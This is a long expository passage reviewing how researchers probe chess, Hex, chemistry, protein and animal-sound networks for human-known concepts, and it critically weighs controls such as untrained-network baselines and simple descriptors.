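Many scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and then rose quickly. Scores typically stopped rising with depth after about ten layers. A second training run from different random weights gave similar plots. Probe results like these are usually more stable across runs than labels for single coordinates, because a probe can find the same information even if its location in the network differs between runs.

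The gradual rise across layers is partly due to the network's structure. Each calculation in AlphaZero's layers combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop at the far end of a diagonal takes several layers to cross the board. A probe in the first layer can detect a capture from nearby but not one from a distance.

Threats and imbalance (a bonus for particular combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) are more surprising, because training first made them easier to read, but later layers then made them harder. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last layer would have missed these quantities.

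Even at their best, probes predicted Stockfish's threat score fairly poorly, although they did well on specific threats such as a possible queen capture. Stockfish's score depends on both which threats are on the board and how much weight each one gets. As with mobility, AlphaZero may represent the same threats but weight them differently.

The lasso penalty complicates some of the other results. McGrath and colleagues suspect that it affects pawn quantities most, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the relevant information is spread over many coordinates. It also changes how to interpret the raw-input control. Probes could read each side's piece count from the input, but they could predict the difference between the two sides only after the network was trained. From the viewpoint of the side to move, that difference is an exact weighted sum of the ones and zeros in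 the input, so a linear probe without a penalty could compute it at layer 0. It would need weights on hundreds of inputs, which the penalty discourages. In this case, training allowed a probe to read the difference from a few coordinates.

### What the largest errors had in common

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the best probe for Stockfish's total score, at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

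The positions came from the middle of exchanges. If Black has just taken a queen and White is about to take one back, a formula that counts the pieces on the board shows White a queen down. This does little harm in Stockfish, which searches further during an exchange before it relies on the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its network needs to account for the coming capture. The probe's error therefore suggests that the embeddings contain information the hand-crafted score leaves out.

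The researchers tried this combination of quantity, layer and training stage first, so they did not pick it for its neat result. But the errors are in the probe's predictions, not in AlphaZero's own evaluation. A probe fitted to Stockfish's score could learn that a vulnerable black queen is usually good for White, and then predict too high a score for White in the unusual positions where it isn't. A more direct test would be to compare Stockfish's score with AlphaZero's own estimate of the result in those 12 positions.

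### From encoding to play

To relate the quantities to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues ran a separate regression that uses no embeddings. It predicts AlphaZero's estimate of the result, v, directly from the hand-crafted quantities c₁, c₂ and so on:

v̂ = tanh(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

The tanh function squeezes the sum into the range of v, from −1 to 1. With only differences in piece counts as inputs, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the piece values that beginners learn. With six of Stockfish's quantities as inputs, material gained weight first. King safety, mobility and threats became important only from about 32,000 steps, around the time that probes began to detect many of these quantities. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero, which fits its disappearance from the later layers.

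These weights show only which quantities go along with AlphaZero's evaluations, so confounds are possible here too.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied the same period by examining games between versions of the network from different stages of training, 100 for each pairing. He did this before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, that the version from 32,000 steps had a solid one, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. This order matches the regression weights, although one expert's reading of the games is not a rigorous test.

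McGrath and colleagues write that their probes measure correlation between human concepts and the network's representation, "and not causation in any forms". Chess also makes it difficult to change one quantity in a position without changing another. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its own king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can edit the network's embedding instead of the position, as others have done with a network trained on Othello, but the edited embedding may be unlike any that occurs in play.

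### One engine with two evaluations

AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 search in different ways, so their disagreements are harder to interpret. Stockfish 14.1 allows a closer comparison because it contains both a hand-crafted formula for evaluating positions and a small neural network that evaluates them much better than the formula does. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) ran both on the same 100,000 positions.

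The formula is a sum of 13 hand-crafted quantities. Pálsson and Björnsson report that the best weighted sum of these quantities explains less than 50% of the variance in the network's output. They measured each quantity's contribution with Shapley values, which average how much the quantity adds to R², the share of variance explained, over every order in which the quantities could be added. For example, if material alone gives an R² of 0.5, mobility alone gives 0.3, and both give 0.6, then material adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4, and mobility's is 0.2.

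| Quantity | Shapley value, network | Shapley value, formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (marks down endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

The Shapley values of all 13 quantities should add up to the R² of the full regression. They add up to 1.00 for the formula, as expected, but to 0.75 for the network, which doesn't fit the figure of less than 50%. The overall level of agreement is therefore uncertain. The result for king safety is clearer, since its value for the network is less than a quarter of that for the formula.

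The network may still take king safety into account. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack by a rook or queen, while the network's evaluation of such attacks was more realistic. They conclude that the network has learned a better way to evaluate king safety. This is plausible given how much the network improves the engine, but it rests on their reading of selected positions. They had no formula for the better version, so they couldn't probe for it.

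They probed for the formula's quantities in the network's input and after its first hidden layer. Every score was higher after that layer. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space, one of the least important quantities in the regression, hardly changed.

Stockfish's network also recognised forks and upcoming pawn promotions without any search. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's one-move look-ahead to its training to predict moves. Stockfish's network does not output moves, so a network can evidently learn to detect such threats without that training.

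### Patterns in Hex

Unlike these two studies, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested, for each quantity, whether the program could act on what a probe had found. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns filling the cells of a hexagonal grid, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-type program on a 9-by-9 board at 21 stages of its training.

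"Evaluation Beyond Task Performance: Analyzing Concepts in AlphaZero in Hex" covers nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same color both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the owner fills the other and the pieces connect. Another pattern is the dead cell, which can't affect the result whichever player fills it.

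For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards with and without it. In the boards without it, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random so that counting pieces would not help the probe. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and kept the labels. The rearranged boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex positions. If a probe did equally well on them, its performance would not depend on what the network had learned about the game. This is a stronger control than random targets because the labels can still be predicted from the boards.

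The probes beat this control for most patterns, though by a smaller margin for dead cells. The last layers encoded a pattern best when completing it would win the game, and the middle layers did when completing it would only help later.

For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per pattern on which the program wins only if it answers each threat correctly. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win. They also tested whether the program avoided filling dead cells, and in about 25% of these tests it still wasted moves that could not affect the game. This isn't good evidence that the network fails to recognise dead cells, because training rewards only the result of the game, and a wasted move in a position that is already won doesn't change that result.

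The program began to improve on the behavioural tests before the probes began to improve. This can happen because the search can find the right reply by trying out continuations, even if the network does not yet encode the relevant property. Training then teaches the network to imitate the search. The timing is only approximate, because each improvement is dated from a 5% rise on a different scale, and a linear probe may miss early nonlinear encoding.

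The researchers acknowledge two other limits of the tests. On every board for the connecting patterns, the opponent is about to complete a chain, so a program that generally blocks such chains might pass. They also didn't check whether the program misplays a pattern on the same boards where its network fails to encode it.

### Concepts that people had not named

McGrath and colleagues also made a first attempt to look beyond their list of quantities by breaking each layer's embeddings into 36 recurring patterns without using labels. One pattern showed how many opposing pieces could move to each square, but most patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

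Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts absent from human play. They worked with the layers in which AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than human games. In layer 19, for example, a large sample of positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games.

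They then used AlphaZero's search to find candidate concepts. For a given position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the embedding of a position in the preferred continuation and z⁻ is its counterpart in a worse one. Among the vectors that meet all these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights. It represents something that the preferred plan has more of throughout. They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.

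The vector has 16,384 coordinates and has to meet far fewer conditions, so a suitable one will nearly always exist, even if the plan has no general idea behind it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to a weaker network. Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20% of the time, trained it on example positions for each concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only vectors that were easier to reconstruct from the embeddings of AlphaZero's games than from those of human games, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

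The first filter has a weakness. A student network trained on a concept's examples outperformed one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when the test used random positions. The examples may have been more useful for training in general, in addition to whatever the student learned from them about the concept.

The same uncertainty affects the test with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

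Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and note that the players may simply have become more willing to consider unnatural moves. Another group of grandmasters could test that by studying unrelated AlphaZero solutions between the two rounds, much as random positions served as a comparison for the student network. The concepts are also hard to describe. The researchers describe one as improving the placement of pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, which combines several ideas chess players already have.

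### Deeper layers of newer networks

Several later studies examine transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed an 18-layer transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays at grandmaster level without search. They used positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts. The probes' accuracy in detecting these concepts reached about 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

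The probes don't support that conclusion. As with threats in AlphaZero, a falling score could mean that the network has already used the information or has encoded it nonlinearly. The study also compares layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 only with each other, not with the raw input or an untrained network, so the high early scores may have little to do with training.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. They report that accuracy dropped by 10–20% and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drops in their table are smaller, from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Probes fitted only on Chess960 often did worse still, which they take as a sign that these positions are harder for the network to parse. A simpler explanation is that the Chess960 set has only 240 positions, very few for fitting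 a probe to 1,024 coordinates.

The layer where a concept matters can also change while the weights stay fixed. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a skill rating as part of its input. Litman switched off its attention heads, which pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of the heads, weighted by these effects, shows roughly where the network computes the move. For knight forks that win a queen, raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 shifted this average 0.88 layers deeper. The shift was smaller for blunders and quiet moves. A claim that a network computes something in a particular layer may therefore hold only for the inputs tested.

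The clearest example of a network encoding information it does not use comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained the same way as AlphaZero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the embeddings from each layer directly to the network's output stage to see which move it would choose at that point. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. In the 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles they collected, a probe could still predict the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved.

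The forgotten solutions were mostly sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. To describe this change, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's quantities without fitting a probe. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a quantity on average:

preference = Σ p(m) × Δc(m)

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the quantity. If a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that lowers it by 10, its preference is 14 − 3 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

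The researchers then changed the embeddings at layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe moves often overrides a solution the network has already found, but weaker evidence that the network represents threats the way Stockfish does. The researchers found the direction by calculating which change to the embedding would shift the final move probabilities towards riskier moves. That calculation would work even if no layer computed Stockfish's threat score. They describe the hand-crafted quantities only as proxies for whatever the network uses.

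## Networks trained on elements, proteins and animal sounds

Many quantities in chemistry and biology, unlike mobility in chess, come from laboratory measurements, and a list of chemical formulas or protein sequences contains them only indirectly. A network may appear to have rediscovered one of these quantities if the embeddings it learns from such a list track it. The best-known examples, from 2018 to 2021, concern chemical elements, proteins and animal calls, and the quantities appeared in the embeddings for quite different reasons.

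### Elements from formulas

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Atom2Vec*, tried to learn the chemistry of the elements from compounds' formulas alone, without recorded properties or crystal structures. They used compounds of two to four elements, which make up nearly 90% of a database of about 60,000 inorganic compounds. For each element in a formula, they noted its "environment", meaning the number of atoms of that element and the rest of the formula. In Bi₂Se₃, bismuth has the environment (2)Se₃ and selenium has (3)Bi₂.

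They counted how often each of 85 elements occurred in each of 54,032 environments and scaled each element's row of counts to length 1. Singular value decomposition, a matrix method closely related to PCA, then compressed each row to 20 numbers. Elements with the same or similar environments get similar vectors. In a toy example of seven compounds, sulphur and oxygen share no environment, but the method can still give them similar vectors because their environments contain similar elements.

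This does not involve a neural network. Zhou and colleagues also fitted vectors by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, but those vectors were worse.

Clustering the vectors of 34 main-group elements put the alkali metals, alkaline earth metals, halogens and oxygen's column each in its own cluster, but merged the boron, carbon and nitrogen columns into one large cluster. The paper's claim that the groups are exactly those of the periodic table therefore overstates the result. The paper also relies on a comparison by eye and gives no score such as the adjusted Rand index.

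Still, the match is plausible because an element's column largely determines which formulas it appears in. Sodium and potassium each combine with one chlorine atom, while magnesium and calcium each combine with two. Mendeleev relied on such ratios, along with atomic weights, when he drew up his table in 1869. Atom2Vec recovered the columns from much the same evidence, using only counts and a standard matrix method. Chemists may also have shaped the database, since they often look for new compounds by swapping one element for another from the same column.

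Zhou and colleagues then used the vectors to predict the formation energies of elpasolites, crystals with the formula ABC₂D₆. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. A small network with ten hidden units had an average error of 0.15 electronvolts per atom with the learned vectors, and did worse with each element's position in the periodic table. But the researchers had padded the positions with random numbers to make them as long as the learned vectors, and a small network can easily overfit to them. An earlier study of the same task, which used hand-crafted features and a different method, reported an error of 0.1. The claim that the learned vectors are better than human descriptors is therefore weak.

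### Elements from abstracts

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) learned vectors for the elements from text. As *Distributed Representations of Atoms and Materials for Machine Learning* (2021) explains, both methods characterize an atom by its context, but in the 2019 work the context consists of words.

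The team collected about 3.3 million scientific abstracts and kept the 1.5 million that a classifier labeled as relevant to inorganic materials. They trained Word2vec, a network with one hidden layer, to predict the words that appear near a given word. The 200 weights that connect a word to the hidden layer are its embedding.

In a t-SNE layout of 100 element names, chemically similar elements clustered together, and atomic number generally increased from one corner to the opposite one. This comparison was also visual. A simple network given the embeddings as inputs predicted elpasolite energies with an error of 0.056 electronvolts per atom, about a third of Atom2Vec's error. The two errors are not directly comparable, because the word embeddings had ten times as many numbers per element and the dataset was larger.

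In a Berkeley Lab press release, Anubhav Jain, one of the study's leaders, said that the algorithm learned concepts like the periodic table "without telling it anything about materials science". Nobody gave the algorithm a table of the elements, but the abstracts it was trained on contain what materials scientists wrote about their field. A sentence that calls lithium, sodium and potassium alkali metals states the grouping outright, and appearing near the word "alkali" is enough for the three names to get similar vectors in Word2vec. Materials scientists also tend to list elements from the same column together.

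The abstracts also contain indirect evidence, such as which elements occur in similar materials, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the explicit descriptions. A further test could delete class names such as "alkali" and every abstract that mentions the periodic table, then retrain. If the groups still appeared, the explicit descriptions would not have been necessary.

Some chemical knowledge also entered through the training settings, which Tshitoyan and colleagues chose by testing the embeddings on about 30,000 analogies, half of them about materials science. In one analogy, NiFe is to "ferromagnetic" as the alloy IrMn is to "antiferromagnetic". The researchers therefore selected the embeddings partly for agreement with known chemistry, though this is still much less direct than training on element classes.

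The embeddings also contained information that the abstracts did not state outright. Thermoelectric materials turn heat into electricity, and their power factor partly determines how well they do it. The team took 7,663 compounds that never appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword and ranked them by how closely their embeddings matched that of the word "thermoelectric". Physics calculations gave the top ten an average power factor of 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates.

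Nobody had described these compounds as thermoelectrics, but the abstracts did describe related materials that way. One highly ranked compound was likely to appear near "chalcogenide" and "band gap", words also associated with many good thermoelectrics. The ranking may therefore reflect a material's general class, which happens to predict its power factor.

Tshitoyan and colleagues also trained embeddings on abstracts published before various cutoff years. On average, the top 50 predictions were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. This is an impressive forecast of research, but it doesn't measure how good the materials were, and the researchers who chose which materials to study had access to the same literature.

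Later work has added the crystal structure that Atom2Vec left out. The review *Systematic searches for new inorganic materials assisted by materials informatics* describes element vectors built from counts of which atoms surround each element and how they are arranged. The 2026 UNATE network learned from whole crystals, and its element layout also showed chemical families.

### Amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In *Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning*, Alley, Khimulya and colleagues (2019) trained a network called UniRep on about 24 million sequences to predict the next amino acid. Averaging the network's internal state along the chain gives an embedding of 1,900 numbers for the whole protein. Alley and colleagues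 found that a linear combination of UniRep's hidden units could identify the regions of a protein exposed to the surrounding liquid. Bojar (2019), in *Speaking to nature*, a commentary on the work, credited the model with "an advanced understanding of protein features".

In *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, Rives, Goyal and colleagues (2019) trained much larger networks, now known as ESM, on 250 million protein sequences. They corrupted some amino acids in each sequence and trained the network to predict the originals from the rest. The network gives each position in a protein its own embedding, which has 768 numbers in the 12-layer version and 1,280 in the 36-layer version.

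The network also learns one output vector for each kind of amino acid. Rives and colleagues plotted these vectors with t-SNE and coloured them by biochemical class. Water-repelling and polar amino acids formed separate groups. The two negatively charged amino acids, aspartic acid and glutamic acid, formed a pair, as did the positively charged arginine and lysine.

The training objective explains why. The network calculates the probability of each amino acid from the product of its output vector w and the embedding h at the position in question. For aspartic acid (D) and glutamic acid (E), this gives

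log( p(D) / p(E) ) = h · (w_D − w_E) + constant

If aspartate (D) and glutamate (E) fit equally well into every context, the ratio of their probabilities must be the same for every h, so w_D and w_E must be nearly equal, at least along the directions in which h varies. Evolution often replaces an amino acid with one of similar charge or size, so those properties shape the vectors even though the input identifies each amino acid only by an arbitrary symbol.

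Rives and colleagues did not compare the layout with one from an untrained network, but doing so would add little, because an untrained network gives the 20 amino acids random vectors. With random vectors, glutamic acid would have a 1 in 19 chance of being aspartic acid's nearest neighbour. The layout matches several textbook pairs and groups, which is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper does not score the match.

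### Protein structure

Rives and colleagues were more careful about controls when they probed for secondary structure, which describes whether each part of the chain forms a helix, a strand or neither. They fitted linear probes to predict these three classes from the embedding at each position. The table gives the accuracy for one protein family, a domain of the ABC transporters, and for CB513, a standard test set of 513 varied proteins.

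| Input to the probe | ABC transporter domain | CB513 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the amino acid | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| Untrained 12-layer network | 81.8% | 51.9% |
| Same network trained on the ABC transporter family only | 86.4% | 56.5% |
| Same network trained on the full dataset | 90.0% | 73.1% |

For the ABC transporters, the fully trained network improved on amino acid identity by 38.4 percentage points, but the untrained network accounted for 30.2 of them. On CB513, the untrained network accounted for only 3.1 of 24.3 points. It probably did better on the transporters because members of one family fold in similar ways. An untrained network's embeddings still contain information about the position and its surroundings, so a probe fitted on 80 members of the family can learn where that family's helices are. This doesn't work for varied proteins. Reporting only the 90% accuracy on the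 family would have greatly exaggerated what training contributed.

Secondary structure was harder to decode from a network trained on 1% of the sequences than from one trained on all of them, even at points in training when both predicted hidden amino acids equally well.

Rives and colleagues also probed for contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so contacts leave a pattern in the sequences. The probe scores positions i and j with

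score = (P h_i) · (Q h_j)

where P and Q are matrices fitted to known structures. The average AUROC was 0.842 with the trained network and 0.739 with an untrained one. The untrained score is also well above chance, probably in part because amino acids near each other on the chain are more often in contact.

In the supplement to the published version, Rives and colleagues used a stricter test, on proteins whose overall shapes were absent from the probe's training data. They show eight randomly chosen examples of predicted contacts between distant parts of the chain. The trained network beat the untrained one in seven of them, and in six it beat CCMpred, a conventional method that looks for linked mutations in a set of related sequences. The probe received only one sequence at a time, so the network must have supplied information it had learned from other proteins.

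The supplement also contains a weaker result for UniRep. Rives and colleagues fed embeddings from several networks into the same structure predictor and tested it on eight classes of secondary structure in CB513. UniRep's embeddings gave 58.4% accuracy, barely more than the 56.8% from an untrained Transformer. A later ESM network, ESM-1b, reached 71.6%.

This is an imperfect control for UniRep because UniRep has a different architecture, and the developers of a competing network ran the test. The predictor was also a neural network large enough to learn much of the task itself, which narrows the gap between good and bad embeddings. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Bojar's "advanced understanding", at least for secondary structure.

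Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a successor to these networks, and labelled the features with the database annotations they match best, such as binding sites. A random-weight comparison is especially important because some annotations nearly coincide with a single amino acid. For example, only cysteines form disulfide bonds. If half the cysteines in a test set have that annotation, a feature that detects cysteine would find all the annotated positions and be right half the time, for an F1 score (which combines the two rates) of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Even an untrained network's embeddings reflect which amino acid is present, so they could easily yield such a feature. The autoencoder also needs its own control, because the random directions did so well on AlphaEarth.

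### Mouse calls and birdsong

Biologists usually describe animal calls with handpicked acoustic features, such as duration and maximum frequency. *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires* (Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues, 2021) compared such features with those learned by an autoencoder. The researchers turned each syllable into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. The autoencoder learned to compress each picture's 16,384 pixels to 32 numbers and redraw the picture from them. The data included 31,440 ultrasonic syllables from two strains of mice and 14,270 syllables from one male zebra finch.

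UMAP layouts of the mouse embeddings showed smooth gradients in duration, maximum frequency and frequency range. To measure the agreement without a layout, the team predicted each held-out syllable's handpicked features from those of its ten nearest neighbours in the learned space. These predictions accounted for between 64% and 95% of the variance, depending on the feature. Predictions of learned features from handpicked ones were less accurate.

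Goffinet and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder captured most of the information in the traditional features, as well as information those features missed. The first claim is well supported but unsurprising. A call's duration is roughly the width of its mark on the spectrogram, and an autoencoder that gets the width wrong will reconstruct the spectrogram badly. The comparison didn't include an untrained encoder or the principal components of the spectrograms, either of which might also have predicted duration well.

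The difference between the two directions is harder to interpret. Nearest-neighbour prediction uses every feature to measure how similar syllables are, so irrelevant or redundant handpicked features can make the predictions worse. A regression that learned a weight for each feature might have reduced the difference.

Other tests give better evidence that the learned features added something. When the team searched for the syllables most similar to a given mouse call, the learned features reliably returned calls with similar spectrograms, while the features from DeepSqueak, a program for analysing mouse calls, often did not. Male zebra finches sing more consistently when they sing to a female. Variability dropped by 27–37% for each syllable when measured with the learned features, compared with 0–20% when measured with a standard set of birdsong features. Nobody knows the true size of this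 drop, but the learned features also better predicted whether the bird was singing to a female.

The handpicked features also had advantages. The learned features left more than a third of the variance in some of them unexplained. Their meaning also stays fixed, so a biologist can compare durations from two laboratories directly. Learned coordinates are comparable only if the same autoencoder processes both sets of recordings, and they are harder to interpret.

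Many researchers sort mouse calls into distinct types, but the learned embeddings of these calls formed a broad continuum, whereas the zebra finch's syllables formed clear clusters. Because a UMAP layout can distort such patterns, Goffinet and colleagues also checked the full embeddings. Mouse calls were only somewhat more clustered than random points with the same overall spread, and the team could connect even very different calls through a series of real intermediate ones.

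This is good evidence that the calls of the recorded mice don't fall into sharply distinct acoustic types. Other strains may differ, and mice might still hear the continuum as separate categories, as swamp sparrows do with syllable duration.

Biologists have since used this kind of autoencoder to follow learning. *Generative models of birdsong learning link circadian fluctuations in song variability* tracks how the syllables of five young zebra finches changed between about 60 and 100 days after hatching.

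### Why a known quantity appears

A network can come to track a quantity without supervision for at least four reasons, and each suggests a different check.

| Reason | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity shapes the patterns that training rewards | Periodic-table columns in formulas; contacts in protein sequences | Scramble those patterns in the training data and retrain |
| It is a simple function of the input | Duration of a call | Predict it from the raw input or an untrained network |
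| People describe it in the training data | Element classes in abstracts | Remove the descriptions and retrain |
| It goes along with something else the network has learned | Power factor, through a material's class | Test whether the agreement holds within a class |

Scrambling the training data is informative only if it removes some patterns and keeps others. Shuffling the amino acids within every training sequence, for example, would preserve each protein's composition but remove the linked mutations that reveal contacts. A network trained on the shuffled sequences might still recognise some protein families from their composition. If a probe predicted contacts in normal proteins as well from this network as from one trained on the original sequences, the linked mutations could not explain the probe's success.

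More than one of these reasons can apply to the same result. Secondary structure affects which amino acids can occur at a position, but within one protein family a probe can also predict the structure from the position. The element names in abstracts reflect both how the elements behave and what authors wrote about them. A single agreement score cannot show how much each reason contributes.

The choice of training data matters most when the established quantity is wrong or incomplete. Embeddings learned from abstracts will tend to reproduce a mistake that most authors share. Formulas, sequences and recordings depend less on what experts believe, so embeddings learned from them are more likely to expose such a mistake, as those learned from mouse calls may have done.

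## Comparing with untrained networks and simple descriptors

The probe on the untrained protein network reached 81.8% accuracy on the ABC transporters. Such results are not rare and follow from how random weights transform an input.

### How random weights pass a probe

Suppose the random weights of a molecule network turn every carbon atom into the numbers (2, −1) and every oxygen atom into (1, 2), and the network adds these up over the atoms. Ignoring hydrogen, ethanol has two carbons and one oxygen, so its embedding is (5, 0). A linear probe with weights 8 and 4 then predicts 8 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 40, the combined mass of the three atoms (12 + 12 + 16). The same probe gives the right mass for any other molecule of carbon and oxygen. Almost any random numbers would work, with different probe weights, because two coordinates are enough to recover both atom counts. A few hundred coordinates can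 likewise encode the counts of a few hundred kinds of atom or fragment.

Random layers also combine their inputs into new features, which can make a quantity easier to read. The previous example of a quantity that defeats every linear probe was one that equals 1 when two coordinates differ and 0 when they match. Now add a unit u with random weights, which computes 0.7x₁ − 0.4x₂ and replaces negative results with zero. If the layer also passes on x₁ and x₂ unchanged, as many networks do, a linear probe can recover the quantity exactly:

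| x₁ | x₂ | u | x₂ − 2.5x₁ + 5u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

A layer with thousands of random units computes many random combinations of its inputs, and fitting the probe finds the useful ones. This works best for quantities that depend on the input in simple ways. Random weights are very unlikely to carry out a long calculation in which each step depends on the last, such as working out a forced checkmate.

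The architecture helps too. Designers usually build some chemistry into a network for molecules by making it pass information along chemical bonds, so each atom's numbers reflect its neighbours even before training.

### Three comparisons

Comparisons with random labels, simple descriptors and an untrained network test different explanations for a high score. Suppose a probe on a trained network predicts some property with an R² of 0.90. If the same probe scores zero on random labels, it can't fit just any labels. If a probe on hand-computed descriptors scores 0.60, the embedding contains information that the probe can't extract from those descriptors. But the architecture could be responsible for that advantage, and if an untrained network scores 0.89, training added almost nothing to the score.

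A researcher who made only the first two comparisons would probably conclude that the network had learned the property. The third comparison is therefore the most important for claims of rediscovery. It also takes little compute, because it needs only the network's architecture and no training.

### Drug-like molecules

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) makes all three comparisons for SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions one step at a time. SynFlowNet was rewarded during training for molecules with a high QED, a score that estimates how drug-like a molecule is from simpler properties.

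The embeddings initially appeared to encode chemical properties. The team took the 256-number embeddings of 32,054 molecules and compressed them to 128 factors with an autoencoder. One factor correlated with molecular size at 0.76, and two others correlated with polarity at −0.57 and 0.54. Linear probes on the full embeddings predicted size with an R² of 0.996 and drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586, and detected halogen atoms perfectly. On random labels, the probes did no better than chance.

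The team ran the same probes on a network with the same architecture and random weights. It scored 0.581 for drug-likeness, only 0.005 less than the trained network. Training improved none of the eleven scores by more than 0.036. The largest gain was for flexibility, the number of bonds that can rotate, and the untrained network did slightly better on size. Size is molecular weight on a different scale, so only ten of the eleven properties are distinct. A S and colleagues conclude that the probe scores reflect the architecture and the way it represents atoms. They also attribute the factor correlations largely to the architecture.

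The result for drug-likeness is the most surprising, since training rewarded it directly. But SynFlowNet's task is to choose steps that lead to a molecule with a high QED, not to output the QED itself. The trained network can do this and the untrained one cannot, so training clearly taught it something that these probes do not detect. A quantity closer to its task, such as how drug-like a half-built molecule can still become, might show a larger gain.

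The comparison with the descriptor baseline gave less stable results. The descriptors were simple counts, such as the number of rings, and a chemical fingerprint that records which small fragments a molecule contains. For each property, the team removed any count that defined it. When they split the molecules at random, the descriptors beat the embeddings on four properties, by as much as 0.202 for flexibility, and the embeddings never led by more than 0.036.

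A random split can put near-copies of a molecule in both the training and test sets, so the team repeated the test with a split by scaffold, the core of a molecule without its side groups. No test molecule shared a scaffold with the training set. The embedding's score for drug-likeness barely changed, but the descriptors' score fell from 0.612 to 0.568. The embeddings now led on six properties, tied on two and trailed on three.

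To explain the result on the scaffold split, A S and colleagues suggest that fingerprints depend more on familiar scaffolds than graph-based features do, whether or not the network is trained. Without the untrained network for comparison, the result would be good evidence that SynFlowNet had learned chemistry that carries over to new molecules. Their explanation is plausible because the trained and untrained networks performed similarly on the random split, but the team did not run the untrained network on the scaffold split.

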